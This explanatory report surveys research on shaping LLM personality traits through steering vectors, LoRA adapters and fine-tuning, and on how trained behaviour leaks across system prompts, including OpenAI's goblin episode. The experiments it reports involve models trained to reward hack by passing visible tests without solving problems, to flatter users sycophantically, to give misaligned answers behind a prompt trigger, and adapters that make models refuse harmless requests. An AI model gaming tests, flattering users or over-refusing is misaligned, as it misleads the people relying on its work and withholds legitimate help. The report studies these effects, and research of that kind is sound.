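Suppose a model's sycophancy is at level 2 and the training examples show level 8. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the extra 6 levels. If a steering vector already adds those 6 levels during training, fine-tuning should change the weights little in that direction, and sycophancy should return to about 2 once the developer removes the vector. If the vector adds only 4 levels, the weights learn the remaining 2, and the model ends up at level 4 without the vector.

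The clinic company could use this method to teach the shared model about its products from old support chats without teaching it to flatter customers. But the method wouldn't limit agreeableness to the support chat. All features use the same fine-tuned weights, so any side effects appear in every feature and remain after the vector is removed.

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering in a 2025 LessWrong post because it preserved scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) pointed out that such tests measure only ability, and also measured refusals in their audit. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning without the vector raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%.

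The table shows the trait scores that remained at the highest strength. It also shows how often the models complied with harmful requests on HarmBench, one of three safety benchmarks, at strengths of 0 and 3.

| Model and trait | Trait score remaining | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
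| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had happened by a steering strength of 1.25, when hallucination scores were still above 96%. General knowledge and coherence stayed about the same throughout, so a developer who measured only those and hallucination would have missed the change in refusals.

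The side effect was welcome here, but it may partly reflect the training data. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination examples complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on sycophancy examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data made the models less likely to refuse, and that much of the vector's effect may have been to counteract this.

The vector against sycophancy reduced sycophancy more in two of the three models, and its effects on refusals were small and mixed. Results also differed between safety benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with harmful requests stayed the same on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, and rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the clinic company couldn't rely on one benchmark to judge whether preventative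 steering had made its model less safe, and it would need to check refusals in all four features.

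## Do separate adapters keep one feature's or user's tuning apart?

Separate adapters keep one feature's tuning from affecting the others if the software loads each adapter only for the right requests. Nothing in the adapter itself limits where it applies. While loaded, an adapter can change any of the model's traits, including ones the developer wanted to leave alone. Adapters for individual users work the same way but are harder to train well, because most users supply few examples.

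### How an adapter changes the model

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing those matrices and training a small addition to each one. If a frozen matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the output with the adapter is

Wx + BAx

A and B are thin matrices. A condenses the input to a few numbers, and B expands these back to full size. The adapter's rank is how many numbers A produces. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W contains.

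For example, suppose x = (2, 1) and the frozen matrix turns it into (4, 3). In a rank-1 adapter, A might add the two inputs to get 3, and B might multiply that by 0.5 and −1 to get (1.5, −3). Adding this to the frozen matrix's output gives (5.5, 0). A developer can also scale the adapter's contribution. At half strength the output is (4.75, 1.5), at zero it is the original (4, 3), and at −1 it is (2.5, 6), because the contribution is subtracted instead of added.

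B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. A standard steering vector adds the same numbers to every activation, but an adapter adds BAx, which depends on the input x. An adapter can therefore learn its own condition and treat different kinds of text differently.

Adapters take up little storage space. Hu and colleagues made a 35 MB adapter for GPT-3, using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. The model itself has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 GB. Storing one copy of GPT-3 with 100 such adapters would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for 100 fine-tuned copies.

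### The router provides the separation

Software can keep an adapter separate, calculating Wx and BAx for each request and adding them, or merge it by storing W + BA as a single matrix. Merging takes no extra time per request, but that copy of the model then applies the adapter to every request it handles until the software subtracts BA to restore W.

Hu and colleagues point out that a model with an adapter merged into it can't easily process requests for different adapters together. If the adapters are kept separate, the software can choose one for each request, though this is somewhat slower. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from one base model.

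The clinic company could therefore run one model for all four features and use an adapter to make it more agreeable only in the support chat. For the other three, the software would leave out the adapter's term, BAx, which rules out direct context leakage.

Apple has used separate adapters in its products. In 2024, it described language models that used plug-in adapters to specialise "on-the-fly for the task at hand". Its 2026 image model still has adapters for particular editing features, such as reframing photos.

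A separately fine-tuned full copy of the model would isolate the support chat just as well. The router would send support requests to the copy and everything else to the original, but the company would have to store and run two models. A full copy and an adapter are closely related mathematically. *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracts a model's original weights from those of a copy fine-tuned for one Big Five trait. A developer can scale the difference and add it to a model, much like an adapter, though it is as large as the model itself.

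An adapter may disturb the model's existing behaviour less than full fine-tuning does. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites work by Biderman and colleagues in which models trained with low-rank updates learned less new material but also kept more of their existing behaviour. Adapters can still do harm, though. Ibrahim and colleagues used LoRA adapters to train the open models that became warmer but less accurate.

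### Ten adapters for five traits

*Persona Cartography*, which tested how long a trait lasts in conversation, is mainly a study of what personality adapters do. The researchers trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. They wrote a description of each character, such as one that is high in agreeableness and doesn't stand out on the other traits. Another model then wrote pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers trained the adapter on these pairs, then on text in which the model reflected on its character and talked to itself. They did this for six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but ran the full set of tests only on Llama-3.1-8B.

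In Llama, each of the ten adapters changed its intended trait more than any other trait, but also changed some of the others. The adapters had rank 64, but the effects remained strong at rank 1, so changing a personality trait apparently takes very few trained parameters.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft, used the same character descriptions to train ten adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. Each adapter moved its trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. The table gives each change as a percentage of the available room on the scale. If a model starts at 5 on a scale that ends at 7, a change of +60% takes it to 6.2.

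| Trait | Adapter to raise it | Adapter to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +60% | −36% |
| Extraversion | +64% | −21% |
| Openness | +68% | −23% |
| Conscientiousness | +35% | −48% |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | +10% | −26% |

Developers can adjust the strength of these adapters without retraining them. In *Persona Cartography*, traits mostly rose or fell steadily as the researchers increased an adapter's strength. Negative strengths also worked. Gemma-3-27B tends to become frustrated when it can't solve a puzzle, and applying the adapter for raising neuroticism at a strength of −1 had a similar effect on this frustration to applying the adapter for lowering neuroticism. If the support team found its assistant too effusive, it could reduce the adapter's strength from 1 to 0.6 and test again.

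### Adding adapters together

A developer can combine traits by adding together the BAx terms of several adapters. When researchers combined an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, both traits ended up close to the levels their own adapters had produced alone. Changes in the other three traits were harder to predict.

The Qwen draft is less encouraging. It compared the actual changes in personality from ten mixtures with the sum of the separate changes, and the median error was 53% of the predicted change. If the sum predicted a rise of 1 point, the typical error would be about half a point. The draft used a different model and more complicated mixtures, so the two results may not conflict. Still, a company that combines adapters should test the combination rather than rely on results for each adapter.

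Applying adapters at a high combined strength also damages the model's abilities. With five adapters on Llama at once, general knowledge probably declined little as long as their strengths totalled no more than about 2, for example 0.4 each. Above that, losses became more likely, though they depended on the combination of adapters. Larger models seemed to work at higher totals before losses appeared.

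### Side effects on refusals and apologies

The adapter that lowered agreeableness also made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Agreeableness here meant more than obedience, because the character description also included altruism and concern for others. The adapter may therefore have made the model less concerned about harm as well as less cooperative with users.

Raising agreeableness had the opposite effect, making the model less likely to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. For the clinic company, those extra refusals might be the bigger problem, since few customers in a support chat attempt jailbreaks. Adding an adapter for conscientiousness kept most of the safety benefit with few extra refusals.

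The researchers also trained a control adapter, using the same procedure but a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. They measured how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. The control changed this rate almost as much as the adapter for raising agreeableness did. Much of the apparent effect of agreeableness may therefore come from the training procedure, as with the drift that Hunter and colleagues found. Alternatively, telling a model to be average on every trait may itself change its character.

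The clinic company could train a control adapter on ordinary support replies, then compare its agreeable adapter with the control and the original model. If both adapters apologised to customers who wrongly disputed an invoice, making the replies less warm wouldn't fix the problem.

### One adapter for each user

The same routing can select an adapter by user. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced OPPU, which trains a separate adapter on each user's history. Sui, Malla and colleagues compared OPPU with retrieval, which adds relevant items from the user's history to the prompt, in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026). All versions used Llama-2-7B, already tuned for the task. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

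| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | One adapter per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 |
| Titles of research papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
| Rewording tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 |

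The adapters did better than retrieval on five of the six tasks, though only slightly on tweets. They may have a larger advantage when a request is unlike anything in the user's history. When the OPPU researchers removed the most similar items from each history, retrieval did little better than no personalisation, while the adapters still performed well.

The advantage depends on having enough data. With only one item of history per user, the adapters' accuracy on news categories was 79.3%, one point above no personalisation. *PLUME* (2026) warns that adapters often overfit when trained on the small amount of data a typical user has, learning the particular examples instead of the general pattern.

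Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, tested separate adapters with eight examples per user. Two small Gemma models wrote product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of research papers. Each user's adapter started as a copy of a shared adapter trained on many other users, then was trained briefly on the user's own examples. The personal adapter scored higher than the shared one for only 49% to 60% of users, depending on the task and model. Putting the examples in the prompt was less reliable, improving results for between 3% and 61% of users.

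A hypernetwork, which reads a user's examples and generates an adapter without further training, gave better results. Its adapters outperformed the shared adapter for 51% to 87% of users. The hypernetwork had been trained on examples from thousands of other people, so it could infer from eight examples which kind of writer the user resembled. It would therefore probably work less well for unusual users. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) takes a similar approach but generates the adapter from a profile of the user.

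These tasks measure how well a model imitates or predicts a user, not how agreeable it is. A person who wants a friendlier assistant doesn't need it to write like them. The clinic company could train one adapter on pooled conversations and load it for everyone who picks the "friendly" setting. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, estimates that an adapter needs 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. A single nurse could not collect that many, though a support team could.

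Pooling would also avoid a risk of personal adapters. If the company trained an adapter on replies that one nurse had liked, the adapter might make the model repeat her opinions, as stored memories do. The company could read through a list of memories and delete the one causing the problem, but an opinion would be harder to find in the adapter's weights.

### Sharing parts between users

Separate adapters take up a lot of space when there are many users. In experiments by Sui and colleagues, each OPPU adapter had 4.19 million parameters, and adapters for 1,024 users would need 8.60 GB. Much of what they store is duplicated across users. Sui and colleagues took 32 of about 4,000 possible directions from one group of users' adapters and found that they accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1%.

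The paper's own method, LINEUP, stores one copy of the part users share. It trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many users and combines four of them for each request, based on the user's history and the request itself. Only eight numbers are specific to each user. The system needs about 151 MB for 1,024 users. It scored higher than OPPU and retrieval on all six tasks, with 64.5% on film tags.

Other methods assemble a new user's adapter from those of existing users. *Personalized Pieces* (2024) combines pieces of adapters and needs about 38 times less storage than a full adapter for each user. *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging* (2025) merges whole adapters, and did better than the piecewise method with as little as 20% of the training data. But sharing can lose much of the benefit of personalisation. In Sui and colleagues' comparison, the piecewise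 method scored 50.3% on film tags, closer to the 47.0% without personalisation than to the 61.9% with private adapters.

Developers can also train adapters that groups of users share. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes one such method, PROPER, whose router takes the user into account.

Sharing weakens the separation between users, because retraining a shared part can change the answers for everyone who uses it. It also makes routing harder. When LINEUP selected from a random part of its bank instead of using the person's history, accuracy on film tags fell from 63.4% to 49.7%. (Both figures leave out the eight personal numbers.) When it used the history but ignored the current request, accuracy was 58.5%.

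The drop from ignoring the request suggests that any adapter chosen only by user is limited. Sui and colleagues measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions in OPPU adapters for film tags would help with different requests. Differences between requests from the same person accounted for 83% of the variation. An adapter selected by the nurse's name would, like stored memories, apply equally to her invoices and her questions about doses, so the clinic company would have to route by feature as well.

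### Wrong adapters and updated models

Augenstein and colleagues gave each user an adapter that the hypernetwork had generated from someone else's examples, as would happen if the router made a mistake. They then had Gemma 3 1B write product reviews. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 for adapters of two ranks.

| Adapter | Rank 4 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the user's own examples | 34.08 | 34.79 |
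| Shared by all users | 33.06 | 33.41 |
| Generated from another user's examples | 31.93 | 33.10 |

The wrong personal adapter was worse than no personalisation at both ranks. At rank 4, 26% of users scored higher with another user's adapter than with the shared one, so a few spot checks could easily miss the error. A routing mistake in the medicines feature would be even harder to notice, because the replies would be fluent and friendly. The clinic company could set the software to load no adapter when a request lacks a feature name, and to record which adapter produced each reply.

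Merging can remove the separation. If an engineer merged the support adapter into the shared model to make it faster, all four features would become more agreeable. If the router then kept loading the adapter for support requests, the support chat would run on W + 2BA, which applies the adapter's change at twice the intended strength.

Updating the base model causes a different problem, because training fits BA to a particular W and a developer can't assume that BA will have the same effect on a new one. *Persona Cartography* offers some reassurance. The researchers blended Llama's weights with those of the base version that preceded its assistant training, and the adapters still worked when the assistant version made up only a quarter of the blend. But blending two related models is an easier test than switching to a new model with different training.

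Apple required developers to train a new adapter for each version of its on-device model. When the model changed with iOS 26.4 in February 2026, Apple also told developers to retest their prompts and revise them if necessary, but rewriting a prompt takes much less work than retraining an adapter. Developers who use adapters also depend on the provider to keep supporting them. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for a version of the training software for the next operating systems, numbered 27, and was told that Apple no longer supports custom adapters on them.

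The clinic company should therefore keep its training conversations and test questions as carefully as the adapter. It could use them to train a replacement adapter for a new model, or to write a prompt and check whether it produces a similar manner.

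## Why does behaviour trained under one prompt appear under others?

Behaviour trained under one prompt can appear under others because all prompts use the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep the model's answers to other prompts the same. How far the behaviour spreads varies widely, and in small models it tends to spread further when the training prompt barely changes the model's usual activations. Developers can also spread a behaviour by accident if they reuse a model's answers as training data, as OpenAI found when its models began to mention goblins.

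### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

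The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and many of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality at the time. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate per response was nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. The published part of Nerdy's system prompt contains an instruction to use playful language but no mention of creatures.

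*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected early guesses about the cause, including that human raters happened to like goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins. Why the reward favoured creatures remains unclear.

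The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentions rise from 1% to 10% of answers under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates rise tenfold, but narrowness, the difference between the final rates, is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 points. A developer who looked only at that figure would think the behaviour was well contained.

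The pattern among ChatGPT's users was less even. According to a chart from OpenAI, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. Prompts for a plainer style may have discouraged playful metaphors.

Training the model on its own answers probably made the problem worse. Rewards for playfulness made goblins more common in the answers the model wrote during training. Some of those answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This made the model even more likely to mention goblins, including in answers that developers might use in the next round of training. If the examples don't include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins without it.

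OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this instruction.

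During reinforcement learning, mentions of goblins rose even without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit spread directly through the shared weights. The goblins in GPT-5.5's training data suggest that reused answers spread it further. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much each route contributed.

### What ordinary training leaves unprotected

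Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. Zhao and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to

loss = −average of log P(y | s, x)

where s is the training prompt, x is a user's request, y is the desired answer and P is the probability that the model gives that answer. Every term includes the training prompt s. A model that mentions goblins only under s and one that mentions them everywhere can have exactly the same loss. Training has no reason to prefer the first model unless the developer adds examples from other prompts or some other penalty.

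A model with two weights shows why the behaviour might spread even though nothing rewards it elsewhere. Suppose the model's tendency to mention goblins is

score = u + cp

where p is 1 when the Nerdy prompt is present and 0 when it isn't. Both weights, u and c, start at zero, and training raises the score under the prompt to 4. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score. The two weights have equal effects here, so both end at 2. The score without the prompt is now 2 as well, so half the change has leaked. If the training data also included answers from other prompts with a target score of 0, the only solution would be u = 0 and c = 4, and nothing would leak.

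Less of the trained behaviour appears without the prompt when the prompt has a stronger effect inside the model. If p is 3 when the prompt is present, c changes three times as much as u. Training ends with c at 1.2 and u at 0.4, so the score is 0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4 with the prompt and 0.4 without it.

The example may also explain why mentions of goblins rose by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. A language model's word scores are on a logarithmic scale, so adding the same amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every setting. If most of the change went into something shared, like u, we would expect nearly equal relative rises.

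It is a problem for the clinic company when trained behaviour spreads to other prompts, but developers sometimes want this to happen. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain why some training prompts confine a behaviour better than others. They suppose that a language model's default persona influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that each prompt can add a local persona. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default persona and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If it brings out a very different one, fine-tuning mainly changes the local persona, and the behaviour stays with the training prompt.

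To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy about greatest common divisors, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour separately under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 2 × 4 × 15 = 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of a merchant, an angel and a homunculus, and a string of random text.

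Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They put the prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the activations at the last piece of each input, and averaged them. They did the same without a system prompt. The persona distance is

d = 1 − cos(μₛ, μ₀)

where μₛ is the average with the prompt and μ₀ is the average without it. If these were (4, 3) and (3, 4), the cosine would be 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the distance 0.04. The researchers averaged this distance over a band of middle layers.

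Prompts further from the default persona tended to produce narrower behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This relationship is fairly strong, but it leaves roughly half of the variation in Qwen and two thirds in Llama unexplained. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama.

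The prompt closest to what a company might use confined the behaviour poorly. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% on average under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. The clinic company's support prompt would probably also describe a warm, helpful assistant, close to the default persona. If the model is right, agreeableness trained under such a prompt would leak to other prompts more than the manner of a pirate or a ghost.

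Behaviours trained under the same prompt can spread to other prompts to different degrees, so the prompt's distance from the default persona can't explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. Sycophancy may have spread more than goblins because an assistant is already inclined to confirm what users say, whereas it has little prior tendency to mention goblins. The clinic company shouldn't assume that agreeableness will stay as confined to its training prompt as a verbal tic did.

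### Tracing the behaviour inside the model

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the part of the input that each trained behaviour depended on. After the user's message, a chat model receives a short marker that opens the assistant's turn, and this marker is the same under every system prompt.

They used activation patching, replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same request. In some runs they did this for the text before the user's message, and in others for the assistant's marker. If the behaviour became less common, the activations they replaced must have been helping to produce it.

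In the models where the goblin behaviour stayed narrow, replacing the system prompt's activations greatly reduced goblin mentions, while replacing the marker's activations had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the opposite. For reward hacking, the marker mattered more in most models, but the system prompt mattered more as the behaviour became narrower. Replacing activations in the middle layers had the largest effects. In one Qwen model, replacing the marker's activations at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

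The researchers changed the activations directly, so their result is good evidence about where the model carries a behaviour, but weaker evidence that a persona is responsible. A behaviour that appears under every prompt must depend on something present under every prompt, and the assistant's marker is an obvious candidate under any theory of why the behaviour spreads.

### Earlier training can widen later spread

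A correlation between distance and narrowness could have another cause, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change how far a behaviour would spread. They first trained a model without a system prompt, then trained it further under a different prompt. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared when both stages taught it. In each cell, the first figure is for the prompt used in the second stage, and the other is the average for other prompts.

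| Training | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% / 46.4% | 60.5% / 52.3% | 74.2% / 64.5% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% / 0.4% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 78.0% / 27.0% |
| Both stages | 72.8% / 68.0% | 77.5% / 70.8% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

For goblins, the first stage reduced narrowness from 63.5 points to 4.8. This drop exaggerates how much the second stage's effect spread, because the first stage alone had already put goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. Still, the second stage raised that figure by 21.6 points, whereas without the first stage it produced almost no goblins outside its own prompt.

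The results are easier to interpret when the two stages trained different behaviours. After a first stage of goblin training, the narrowness of sycophancy training fell from 20.7 points to 7.4, meaning that sycophancy was less closely tied to its prompt, even though the first stage had not trained the model to praise users' arithmetic. Goblin training had also moved the later prompts' activations closer to the default. The size of the effect varied between behaviours, but the clinic company could see a similar one if it first trained its shared model on product information without a system prompt, then on agreeable support chats.

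In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately reduced the distance. They first trained the model under one prompt to reproduce the answers it gave to 8,000 web texts without a system prompt, then taught it a behaviour under that prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. For comparison, they trained the model to answer under the Nerdy sentence as it would under other character prompts. They also ran a control that changed two prompts unrelated to the later training. The table shows the distance between the Nerdy sentence and the default after the first stage of training and the narrowness of each behaviour after the second.

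| First stage | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy answers like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Nerdy answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Control with unrelated prompts | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default persona had the largest effect on all three behaviours, as the theory predicts. For sycophancy, however, the control hardly changed the distance from the default but still reduced narrowness by 9.1 points, compared with 20.4 for imitating the default. Nearly half of the effect on sycophancy might therefore come from any extra training of this kind. The control didn't reduce narrowness for the other two behaviours. The goblin behaviour remained narrow even when the distance had almost disappeared,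 so distance from the default can't be the only thing that keeps a behaviour narrow.

### Is the persona what matters?

These experiments show that changing a model's earlier training can change how far later behaviour spreads. But the first stage may just have taught the model to ignore the prompt. If a model gives the same answers with and without the Nerdy sentence, later training can't easily make a new behaviour depend on that sentence, which could explain the wider spread without personas.

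Persona distance doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. It compares average activations, which can change for many reasons besides the character a prompt describes, and it can be computed even for a string of random text.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers some evidence that a recognisable cue isn't enough to confine a behaviour to one prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, using one of four short system prompts as a trigger. They then asked it general questions and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. With a session number as the trigger, the rate was 57.1% when the number was present and 48.8% on average when it wasn't. With a prompt describing a homunculus, an artificial life form from alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%.

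The session number identifies the training context as precisely as a character does, but it did much less to contain the behaviour. This fits the persona account, though only one of the four triggers described a character, and a specific date also did better than the session number (60.8% versus 40.3%). At the least, the clinic company would be taking a risk if it relied on a label such as "channel 4" to keep agreeableness in the support chat, because a fine-tuned model may largely disregard it.

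The evidence also comes from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and the context was always a fixed system prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the relationship holds when the context comes from a document or develops over several messages, such as when an invoice dispute gradually turns into a question about a dose. They treat distance as a way to rank training prompts because it doesn't predict an exact leak rate.

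### Does the model explain the goblins?

The goblin case seems at first to contradict the Persona Hierarchy Model. In the small-model experiments, goblin behaviour trained under the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt appeared mostly when that sentence was present, but in OpenAI's models it also appeared under other prompts.

Part of the difference comes from how the behaviour was measured. OpenAI compared relative increases, while Zhao and colleagues subtracted percentages. A rise from almost nothing to 0.4% of answers hardly changes narrowness when it is calculated by subtraction, but people would notice the rise because ChatGPT writes so many answers. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT were also still concentrated under Nerdy, so the behaviour may have been fairly narrow there too if measured in percentage points.

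The training methods also differed. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning in their goblin experiment, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment on programming problems, where cheating was on average at least as common under other prompts as under the training prompt. Because that experiment involved a different behaviour and a different training prompt, it is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning spreads behaviour more widely than supervised fine-tuning.

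OpenAI's models had also been through several stages of training, and the two-stage experiments suggest that earlier training can make behaviour trained later spread more widely. Once answers mentioning goblins were reused in the data for supervised fine-tuning, a model could learn to mention goblins under ordinary prompts without any transfer between personas. The Persona Hierarchy Model is therefore compatible with what happened, but the reused answers may explain the persistence in GPT-5.5 more simply. To test the Persona Hierarchy Model on this case, OpenAI would need to measure the distance of its own Nerdy prompt and repeat the training without reusing any answers.

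### Other explanations

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, offers a more general theory that applies to any model trained by gradient descent, with or without personas. Fine-tuning on a few examples moves the weights mainly in directions that affect the answers to those examples. If the same directions also affect answers to other prompts, those answers have to change too. In the two-weight example above, u is the part the two settings share.

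They prove a lower limit on this spillover for models trained on a few examples to minimise squared error:

spillover ≥ constant × γ² × average squared change on the training examples

Here γ measures how strongly the directions used in training also affect the other inputs. The formula allows a perfectly local change if γ is zero, but some spillover is unavoidable if γ is large.

Awasthi and colleagues found that keeping the weights close to their original values can fail to prevent spillover. In a small network with one attention layer, a penalty on movement made the weights change much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. In some tests, answers changed more for inputs that were less like the training examples.

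Their experiments used artificial data and tiny models, and the guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows. It therefore can't be used to predict with much precision how far behaviour trained on thousands of support chats would leak. But the theory fits well with the results on persona distance. Two prompts that produce similar activations probably also share many of the directions in which training moves the weights, so persona distance may roughly measure this overlap. Researchers could check this by measuring both in the same language models. Overlap could also depend on the behaviour, which might explain why sycophancy leaked more than goblins under the same prompt.

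For a verbal tic, the shared part may just be the word itself. *A balloon effect* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to like, dislike or merely mention an animal. All three kinds of training made a fragment of the animal's name more likely by a similar amount, whether the context was about liking or disliking something. In prompted models, the effect depended on the context. In the last layer of one fine-tuned model, 15% to 25% of the weight change went towards promoting that fragment.

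Similarly, a reward for playful metaphors might have made "goblin" more likely in general, including where nobody wanted a playful metaphor. This can't fully explain the spread, because when small models were trained to use the word under the Nerdy sentence, the habit remained narrow. Agreeableness also involves more than a single word, though some of it could spread this way. The sycophancy training example that Zhao and colleagues print begins by congratulating the user and confirming the answer. A model that has learned to open with congratulations may commit to a wrong answer before doing the arithmetic.

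The same fine-tuning can have opposite effects on different versions of a model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in its original training and fine-tuned each on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned on unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer. The paper suggests that the internal features behind the spread of trained behaviour to other contexts can appear and disappear during the original training. A prompt that confined agreeableness to the support chat in one model might therefore fail to do so in the next, even if the clinic company reused the same training data.

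## Can training keep a behaviour tied to its intended prompt?

Training can tie a behaviour to its intended prompt much more closely than ordinary fine-tuning does, but the developer has to include examples of how the model should behave under other prompts or penalise changes in its behaviour under those prompts. In tests on two small models, these methods cut the average rate of a trained behaviour under other prompts from 39–87% to 4–25%. Most research in this area aims to keep an unwanted trait out of a model, so there is less evidence about confining a trait that the developer wants.

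### Contrast data

The simplest remedy is contrast data, which shows the new behaviour under the intended prompt and ordinary behaviour under many others. The clinic company's dataset might include these examples:

| System prompt | User's message | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Support chat | "You've billed us twice." | Warm apology, then an explanation of the charges |
| None | "You've billed us twice." | Explanation of the charges |
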